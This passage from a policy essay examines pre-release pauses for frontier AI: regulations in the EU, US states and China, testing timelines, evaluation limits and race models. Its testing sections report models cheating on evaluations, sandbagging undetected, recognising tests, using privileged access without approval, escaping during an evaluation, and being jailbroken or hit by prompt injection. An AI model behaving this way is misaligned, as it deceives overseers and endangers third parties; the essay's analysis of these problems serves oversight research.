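Under the code, a developer must set risk levels in advance. These must be "measurable" (quoted by METR) and include at least one level that the model has not reached, so a company cannot rely on thresholds its models passed long ago. Before putting a model on the market, the developer must assess it, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and explain its reasons in a report. If the risks are not acceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced them. The code also calls for outside evaluators in most cases and describes "at least 20 business days" as enough time for most evaluations.

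For Larch, this would mean about four weeks of testing. Evaluators can start before the developer has finished the model, so testing need not delay the release by that long. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, should receive the report by launch. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so officials might read the complete case for Larch's safety three weeks after the public release.

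Developers can release a model without the Commission's approval, but the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

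At $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, five times what six weeks of waiting would cost Larch's developer. A fine that large could make a company wait if it expected to be caught. But the Commission would have to show a breach, which could be difficult when a developer has decided in good faith that a risk is acceptable.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This training threshold is ten times the European one, and a model trained with fewer operations falls outside the law however capable it is.

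A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. No later than the release of each new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. The report and the model can come out at the same time. The developer must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which most release rules do not cover.

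The duty to comply makes a company's own promises legally enforceable. If a developer's framework said that no model would be released before 60 days of outside testing, California could fine the developer for releasing one on day 40. But a framework that says the company "may consider" pausing is almost impossible to break. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

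The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Larch's developer stands to lose $300 million in sales over six weeks, so $1 million equals less than three and a half hours of those lost sales. The developer would probably worry more about bad publicity.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law would thus have required a pause whenever a model posed such a risk, with courts eventually deciding what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it with rules modelled on California's. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, omits the ban. It gives developers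 72 hours to report safety incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The federal government could challenge both laws. Cooper and colleagues note that the Trump administration had already told federal agencies to act against state AI laws, and that the June order did not resolve the matter.

### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this includes most general chatbots.

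The company tests its service, or hires someone to do it, and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there can test the model with their own questions before they send the application to the national office. The procedure is called filing but works like a licence, because the company is not supposed to open the service to the public until the authorities have accepted the filing. The regulator can order an unfiled service to suspend operations, and other laws on data and network security provide for fines.

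A technical standard issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main tests have numerical pass marks:

- A company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable.
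- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of sensitive but legitimate questions, which stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

These tests mainly cover what a chatbot tells the public. They do not measure whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, hides its abilities or escapes from a test environment. Chinese authorities discuss weapons and loss of control in a September 2025 governance framework, but the framework is only guidance. The filing rules also exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public in China. Because the rules regulate services, they do not clearly cover a company that only puts a model's weights online.

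China's regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. A government can therefore require a check before public launch for hundreds of products and still have a competitive industry, partly because every company seeking Chinese users faces the same requirement, just as Pfizer and Moderna both faced the FDA's two-month rule. These figures are weak evidence that the same could be done for catastrophic risk, because a bank of 2,000 questions is much cheaper to run than a laboratory experiment with novices, and the authorities do not publish how many applications they refuse.

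### Which rules make a model wait

| Text | Models covered | Clock | Release condition | Stop authority | Penalty | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta policies, late 2025 | Models that reach a danger threshold | None | Adequate safeguards or an accepted safety case | The company | None in the policies | Conditional pause |
| xAI policy, August 2025 | xAI's models | None | Scores within set limits | The company | None in the policy | Weak conditional pause |
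| Anthropic policy, July 2026 | Its most capable models | None | Set by the company if it leads and the risk is significant | The company | None in the policy | Narrow conditional pause, plus reports |
| US order, June 2026 | Models the NSA's director designates | Up to 30 days before partners get access | None | Nobody under the order | None | Voluntary access |
| White House accord | Signatories' frontier models | None per model | None | The company | None | Voluntary controls and audits |
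| EU AI Act and code | Models with systemic risk | No fixed wait; 20 business days for most evaluations | Risks the developer finds acceptable | The developer before launch; the Commission can intervene | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Standing check, conditional pause |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Report due by release | None beyond the company's own framework | The company | Up to $1 million per violation | Duty to report |
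| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California's | Report due by release | None beyond the company's own framework | The company | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Duty to report |
| China's measures | Public services that can influence opinion | Until the regulator accepts the filing | Passing the security assessment | The Cyberspace Administration | Suspension, and fines under other laws | Standing pause |

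The European rules are the hardest to classify. Every covered model must go through an assessment, whether or not anyone suspects it is dangerous, and may not launch until the developer itself has accepted the result. A company that wanted to release Larch on day 61, over its evaluators' doubts, could write a report explaining why it found the risk acceptable. The code works much like a standing pause if the developer is honest, but a reckless developer faces no outside authority until the Commission steps in, possibly after the launch.

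California's law could make a standing pause enforceable without new legislation if a developer wrote one into its framework, with a minimum period and a named outside body that must agree to the release. The state could then fine the developer for breaking that commitment, but could not stop it from rewriting the framework first. Anthropic's February revision, made eight weeks after the law came into force, moved away from such a commitment.

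## How long the checks take and what they can detect

The right minimum waiting period before a release depends on what testers can find out in that time. In the cases published since late 2024, outside testers have mostly had between three working days and three weeks with a frontier model before its release. Good testers can find serious faults that quickly, but stronger evidence takes months, and some doubts would remain however long the wait.

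### How long outside testers have had

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that developers and evaluators had published, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking its results. Most of the table below comes from that list. The last two rows cover later models, which METR (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

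| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
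| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | Unclear; no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
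| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan | Unclear |

Developers often don't disclose testing time, so these cases may not be typical. OpenAI's earlier testing campaigns look longer. It began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, and outside testers tried versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release. But those figures cover whole campaigns, and individual testers may have had the model for less time.

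Testing may also take up only part of the time that evaluators have access to a model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, and the system card states only that this included at least two or three days of attempts to make the model misbehave. The longest recent window was for GPT-5, which METR received on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release. The EU's code of practice gives that same period as enough for most evaluations.

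Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second version two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. A rule requiring a finished assessment from Apollo would have delayed the release, but a rule requiring only that Anthropic give Apollo access would not have.

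### How an evaluation works

An evaluation for catastrophic risk starts with a specific threat, such as a novice making a pathogen with a model's help. Evaluators ask biologists which stages of the work stop most people who try it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls these stages bottlenecks. If a model can get a novice past all of them, the threat is serious. Evaluators can choose the threat and identify its bottlenecks years before a particular model exists.

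They then build tasks to stand in for the dangerous work, since nobody can ask volunteers to make a real pathogen. For one of its tests, OpenAI had scientists write 156 questions by taking laboratory procedures they had used themselves, introducing realistic mistakes, and asking what had gone wrong. Twelve biologists with doctorates answered the questions, and OpenAI set its warning level at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%. Everything except the model's score could be ready before training finished.

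Next, evaluators try to draw out everything the model can do. They give it tools and plenty of time, and they often use a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser without expert guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours against a build that turned out to lack some of the browser's protections, then took another 12 hours to break the official release. A test that ended after one day would have missed this ability.

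This stage needs the final model or something very close to it. Some developers test snapshots taken during training and use automated measurements to check that later changes are small. The Frontier Model Forum warned in April 2025 that these techniques were not yet reliable.

Testers check safeguards last because the developer has to build them first. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that got round OpenAI's protections against misuse for hacking. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. A pause therefore needs to leave some days for testing after the last fix, which a fixed end date doesn't guarantee.

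Evaluators must also interpret the results, which can be harder than getting them. OpenAI has a 60-question quiz on practical laboratory knowledge with a warning level of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% if its refusals count as wrong answers and 90% if they count as right ones. OpenAI reported both figures and suspects that the quiz has become too easy to tell strong models apart.

METR had a bigger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more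 than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had supplied.

The Frontier Model Forum estimates that comparing a new model with its predecessors takes days, and that testing it on the bottlenecks takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. As with the reactor at Vogtle, most of the preparation can happen before the pause, but AI tests quickly become less useful. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a hacking test built from 41 known flaws, even at its lowest effort setting. OpenAI thinks the model may have done so well partly because its training data included old flaws, so the company built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed more recently.

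### What a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose a model fails dangerously in a fraction *p* of the tasks people give it, and evaluators run *n* tests. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,000 tests and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 5%. Evaluators who see 3,000 clean results can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. After *n* clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same rule limited what the COVID-19 vaccine trials could reveal about rare side effects.

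If a popular model carries out ten million tasks a day, a limit of 1 in 1,000 would still allow up to 10,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests. A longer pause lowers the limit only in proportion to its length. Testers who can run 3,000 tests in a week could run about 26,000 in 60 days, which would lower the limit to roughly 1 in 8,600.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the model will face in real use. Testing three thousand variations of one task reveals little about a different task. OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets in some very difficult hacking problems to see whether GPT-6 Astra would attack them when it got stuck. It never did, but OpenAI says this is limited evidence about other situations because the test involved only two planted services.

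A random sample of requests doesn't represent attackers, who search for the one request in a million that works and then repeat it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, used 1,810 selected attacks to try to misdirect GPT-6 Astra with instructions hidden in the material the model was working on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but an attacker who can try many scenarios will still succeed in some of them.

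Developers can make tests more realistic by using real work. OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have handled more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Finding no failures in that many tasks would have put the failure rate below about 1 in 18,000. But Astra sometimes overstepped, for instance by using privileged access without clear approval, though it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI cautions that its engineers' tasks differ from its customers', so the result mainly applies to internal use.

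### A slower test with 153 novices

Quizzes and simulations are quick because they leave out most of the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners in an actual laboratory. Of the 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, 77 were assigned to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

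Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Using a harmless virus common in gene therapy, they worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% in the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task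 about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

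The results appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then the models that participants had started with were nearly eight months old or older, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks earlier. Larch's 60-day pause would have covered the laboratory sessions and left two days to recruit the participants and analyse the results. The evaluators in that example had a result from novices by day 20, which would require a much shorter exercise.

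The Frontier Model Forum considers such studies too expensive to repeat for every model and suggests running them occasionally to learn how well the quicker tests predict real ability. In 2025 the leading models already beat experts on written biology tests, but in the trial they helped beginners only modestly with lab work. Newer models may help more. According to Transformer, SecureBio judged that GPT-5.5 could give better advice than an expert on virology experiments that had gone wrong, and in September it recorded its highest scores yet on two virology tests with GPT-6 Astra.

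In 2025, several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues report. The companies acted as if the models would, and released them with extra safeguards. Testers then need to find out whether the safeguards hold, which a team of experts can investigate in days. This approach doesn't work for a model whose weights will be published, because users can remove the safeguards.

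### When a model recognises a test

The rule of three works only if a model behaves in tests as it would in real use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on evaluations without its monitors noticing. This does not show that Astra underperforms when nobody asks it to, but it makes a low score on a dangerous skill weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks that skill.

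A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well in it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one model in ten has a dangerous tendency and that a test exposes it 90% of the time. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1%. If dangerous models recognise half of these tests, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 6%. If they recognise every test, the chance stays at 10%, even after another 3,000 tests.

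A better score can be hard to interpret. In June METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's faults, which included cheating and hiding its misbehaviour, were so easy to see, because this showed that OpenAI's monitoring worked and that the company was willing to share what it found. METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

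Three months later OpenAI published results of roughly that kind. In the test with planted targets, Sol had mounted a substantial attack 55% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as some evidence that its training has made the model better behaved in unfamiliar situations, partly because it had not trained Astra on traps of this sort. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggests that some such improvements may be warning signs. The scores alone can't settle this. Tests that the model has no reason to recognise would help, as would methods that examine what happens inside it instead of how it acts.

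*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions that must hold for a clean result to show that a model is safe. Evaluators must have thought of every important threat and drawn out the model's full ability, and a model that fails a stand-in task must also be unable to do the real task it represents. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, because experts can try to think of whatever a criminal would and can give themselves better access to the model. They currently see no way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a route to harm that no human had considered. They want regulators to require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development when the defence is inadequate.

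### Problems that the checks caught and missed

Pre-release checks have caught problems. The UK institute found the flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI's tests led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests also showed that GPT-6 Astra could break into well-protected software without human guidance, which put it in the highest category for hacking in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before launch and began monitoring customers' use of the model for signs that it was acting against instructions.

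The July attack on Hugging Face was partly a failure of detection. METR had reported a warning sign, Sol's habit of cheating in tests, a few weeks earlier, but OpenAI built its test with the planted targets only after the attack. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* cites the breach as an example of a danger that arises during testing, because OpenAI's models carried it out during a safety evaluation. A longer testing period would have given the models more opportunities to escape, unless OpenAI had also improved the containment.

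When GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September, it had done better than its predecessor on almost all of OpenAI's tests of whether a model respects restrictions. The UK institute published less reassuring results from its simulations more than three weeks later. The two sets of tests put the model in different situations, so both results can be right. If OpenAI had been required to wait for the institute's findings, it would have had to explain the difference before customers had the model.

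### What testers can afford

Axios reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days with a model where they once had weeks. They often share a connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they can't run large evaluations in that time. At 1,000 tests a day, testers who saw no failures in a week could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 2,300, with 95% confidence by the rule of three.

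New tests are expensive as well. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 41 flaws, the same number as in the test GPT-6 Astra has already mastered, would cost $2 million to $4 million. It would also lose its value as software makers fixed the flaws.

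Thorough checks take a lot of people. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, used more than 70 experts to test GPT-5 over several weeks. The 153 novices spent a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. At $20 an hour, their pay would have totaled about $450,000, before any spending on staff or equipment. That is far less than the $300 million that six weeks of waiting would cost Larch's developer, but it is a lot for a non-profit.

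Testers also depend on the companies they test. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but does accept free access and computing credits from developers, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this leads to short testing windows and limited access. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the report as formal oversight.

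Outsiders can seldom check the results by repeating the tests. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) give the example of Claude Mythos Preview in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK institute tested the model independently. But key passages of the risk assessment were redacted, and other researchers could not rerun the evaluations behind it.

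Developers may also be producing models faster than anyone can test them. According to the LessWrong commentary on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 could be trained largely within a week. If one developer produced a candidate every week and each took three weeks to test, evaluators would need three full teams for that company alone. A standing pause would reduce this workload if it made developers choose which candidates to submit.

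### More access and earlier testing

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers could learn more in the same time with better access. It describes three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can send requests to the model and read its answers. At the middle level, they can also see some of the model's internal workings and substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. At the highest, they can examine everything and retrain the model to see what other people could get it to do. The paper suggests the highest level for big jumps in ability and for cases where the release decision depends on the result. Those cases would include most models in a standing pause.

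Developers have reason to worry about leaked trade secrets and the staff time needed to supervise testers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage both with methods other industries use for auditors, such as confidentiality agreements, secure reading rooms and a member of staff who handles requests. Giving testers better access also reduces false alarms, because they can rerun a surprising result to check whether it was a mistake. That matters to a developer whose release has to wait while testers investigate.

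Starting the checks sooner would also gain time. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm long before its release. OpenAI has gone partway toward this. After the attack on Hugging Face, it began requiring models like GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, followed by a period of restricted use. OpenAI runs these tests itself, so outsiders have to trust its account of them.

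METR has begun to study the models that companies use internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes AI agents doing significant engineering work inside AI companies, including software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. OpenAI then only had to update its answers to the main questions in METR's earlier questionnaire for Sol's release. An evaluator who already knows a company's systems can spend more of a short pause checking what has changed.

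In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further and propose making assessment continuous. They point out that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They propose setting conditions under which each finding expires, with automatic monitoring between reviews and a new review after a major release or serious incident. They also want an accreditation scheme to increase the number of qualified auditors, and a separate body to check the auditors' work. They admit that the two most demanding of their four assurance levels are not yet feasible.

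Shared test suites would save evaluators from building duplicate tests and make results from different companies comparable. But once a test is widely known, its questions can end up in training data, and developers may tune their models to pass it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers publish whatever is safe to publish and show the rest to a confidential panel. Under their proposal, a claim that even the panel couldn't check would no longer count as grounds for releasing a model.

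Automation lets evaluators run far more tests in the same time, as OpenAI did with its 54,000 coding tasks. It works best where a computer can mark the answers, though an automated marker can make mistakes. OpenAI found that the public grading program for one hacking test misjudged some results, so it added a second AI agent to check them. Automation can't speed up the growth of living cells, and the novices had to keep theirs alive through three rounds of growth. A pause of several weeks could therefore combine large automated tests with expert attacks on the safeguards, while laboratory trials ran separately on whichever model was newest when they began.

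## What formal models say about waiting and racing

Checks that take weeks and still miss some faults can be worth waiting for, depending on how bad the faults are, how often the checks find them and how much is lost by waiting. Economists and AI researchers have modeled the choice of whether to wait, and the simplest model has one developer and no rivals.

### One developer on its own

Let *p* be the chance that a finished model has a catastrophic flaw, *s* the chance that the checks find it, *m* the chance that the developer can then fix it, and *L* the loss if the flaw stays. A pause that costs *C* is worth it when

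*p* × *s* × *m* × *L* > *C*.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that *p* is 1%, *s* is 50%, *m* is 80% and *L* is $1 trillion. The pause then averts an expected loss of $4 billion. The developer earns $65 billion a year, or about $7.5 billion in six weeks. A six-week pause costs it a tenth of that, about $0.75 billion, so for the world as a whole the benefit of waiting far exceeds the cost.

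This developer, like Larch's, counts only its own share of the loss. If that share is 5%, it expects to gain only $0.2 billion by waiting, so it releases the model. It would wait only if it bore at least 19% of the loss.

| | Counting the whole loss | Counting the company's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss averted when *p* is 1% | $4 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Break-even *p* | 0.19%, or 1 in 530 | 3.75%, or 1 in 27 |
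| Break-even *p* with false alarms | 0.22% | 4.5% |

The break-even *p* is *C* / (*s* × *m* × *L*). If a model's risk is between 0.19% and 3.75%, the public would want a pause but the company would prefer to skip it.

The last row assumes that the checks wrongly flag a fifth of harmless models and that each false alarm delays release by another six weeks. This adds only about $0.15 billion to the expected cost. False alarms would matter far more if each one led the developer to scrap a harmless model worth $10 billion. The pause would then cost the world more than it saved once the checks flagged about a third of harmless models.

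The formula also helps decide how long the pause should be. Each week costs $125 million, so another week is worthwhile for the world if it raises *s* by about 1.6 percentage points. A week in which experts attack new safeguards for the first time could easily do that, but a tenth week of tests that the model recognises as tests probably would not.

The calculation leaves out what users lose while they wait. If they lost more than about $540 million a week, the six-week pause would no longer be worth its cost, even at a 1% risk.

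### Learning by waiting or by using

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but people learn about a technology over time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but might cause a disaster. In the model, each sector chooses between an old technology and the new one. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how powerful the technology has become. A disaster seems less likely with every year that passes without one. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where harm would be smallest and add the others gradually.

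In the worked example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it. The optimal time to full adoption is then about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. A technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly because its disasters would be bigger too, and because its long-run benefits are so large that a delay matters less. Private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early.

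The result assumes that harm is hard to reverse and that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans questions the second assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If people discover harms by using AI, delaying its use also delays the discovery. That generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can abandon the technology later.

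A company can withdraw a chatbot but not published weights, so the argument for waiting is stronger for open-weight models. But a company learns very little from a short wait alone. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, six weeks without a disaster would lower the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous from 20% to 19.9%. The value of a six-week pause therefore has to come from testing, which lets the company learn from the model's use before strangers have it.

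In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both as time passes and as it is used. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much harm to others it would ignore. In this model, the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in. Of the rules that protect equally well against the worst case, it is the only one the regulator would still want to keep at every later stage. However, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly.

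### Several teams in a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The safety level is the chance that the team's AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

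Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.4, and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.4, the other team could win by taking fewer precautions. The leader therefore chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. If the teams minded losing only half as much, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.8 without tempting its rival to overtake.

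With skill spread evenly between 0 and 1, and losing still as bad as a disaster, the equations give these average chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win without reducing its precautions. Letting teams know how close they are to each other also makes it more dangerous, because those that know they are nearly level take almost no precautions.

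Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar effect in a model where companies choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. With two companies, the share is 11% and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the share rises to 50% and the chance of catastrophe to 75%, and with four they reach 95% and 81%. Each company bears only its share of the danger it creates but keeps the full advantage of getting ahead. The inputs are illustrative, including a 75% risk for three companies at full speed, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

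Gan also tests what happens when one of three companies slows down alone, to the pace that would be best for all three. Its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule holding all three companies to that pace would cut the risk to 6%. Slowing alone achieves about 27% of that reduction.

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team makes one choice and cannot react to the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily. Racing ahead of safety research brings more profit but exposes both firms to the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

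As an invented example, suppose racing adds 30 percentage points a year to a firm's profit growth and a rival's racing takes away 20, so each firm gains 10 points if both race. When the risk of disaster from racing is below 10% a year, a firm does better by racing even if its rival would agree to slow down, so both race. Above 30%, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader would rather slow down even if its rival kept racing. Between 10% and 30%, either both firms racing or both slowing down can last. Both would prefer to slow down together, but neither can bring that about alone.

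Hidden progress makes cooperation harder. If a firm can work on an internal model for months before anyone notices, it can build a lead that its rival cannot quickly erase. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the time before others notice such work.

In Armstrong's model, information increases the danger because teams that learn they are level have a reason to cut corners. Information can reduce the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms that can see a rival slowing down have a reason to slow down too. A rule for pauses might therefore work best if it showed everyone who is waiting but revealed less about who is ahead.

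### Why a promise to wait can fail

The praise a company gets for promising to pause has faded by the time it has to keep the promise, and in the example, waiting six weeks will then cost it $0.75 billion. Rivals can predict this from the start, so the promise gives them little reason to wait. Khrushchev left the nuclear test moratorium when testing suited him, and Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause after its rivals did not follow.

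A penalty for not waiting can make waiting the better choice for the company. In the example, the company gains $0.2 billion by waiting but loses $0.75 billion, so the expected fine would have to exceed the difference of $0.55 billion. If regulators had a 50% chance of catching and fining the company, the fine would have to be more than $1.1 billion. At a 10% chance, it would have to be more than $5.5 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.95 billion for this company, which is enough only if the chance of a full fine is above about 28%.

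Third-party control takes the decision away from the people under pressure. A company that needs an auditor's or regulator's consent cannot change its mind at the last moment, provided the auditor or regulator can stop the release and does not share in the profits.

Mutual verification addresses a firm's fear that it will pause while its rivals continue. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In the paper's model, two firms decide when to stop developing permanently, and each learns of the other's stop after a delay. When the delay is long, both may keep racing until a disaster occurs, because a firm that stops falls behind before its rival responds.

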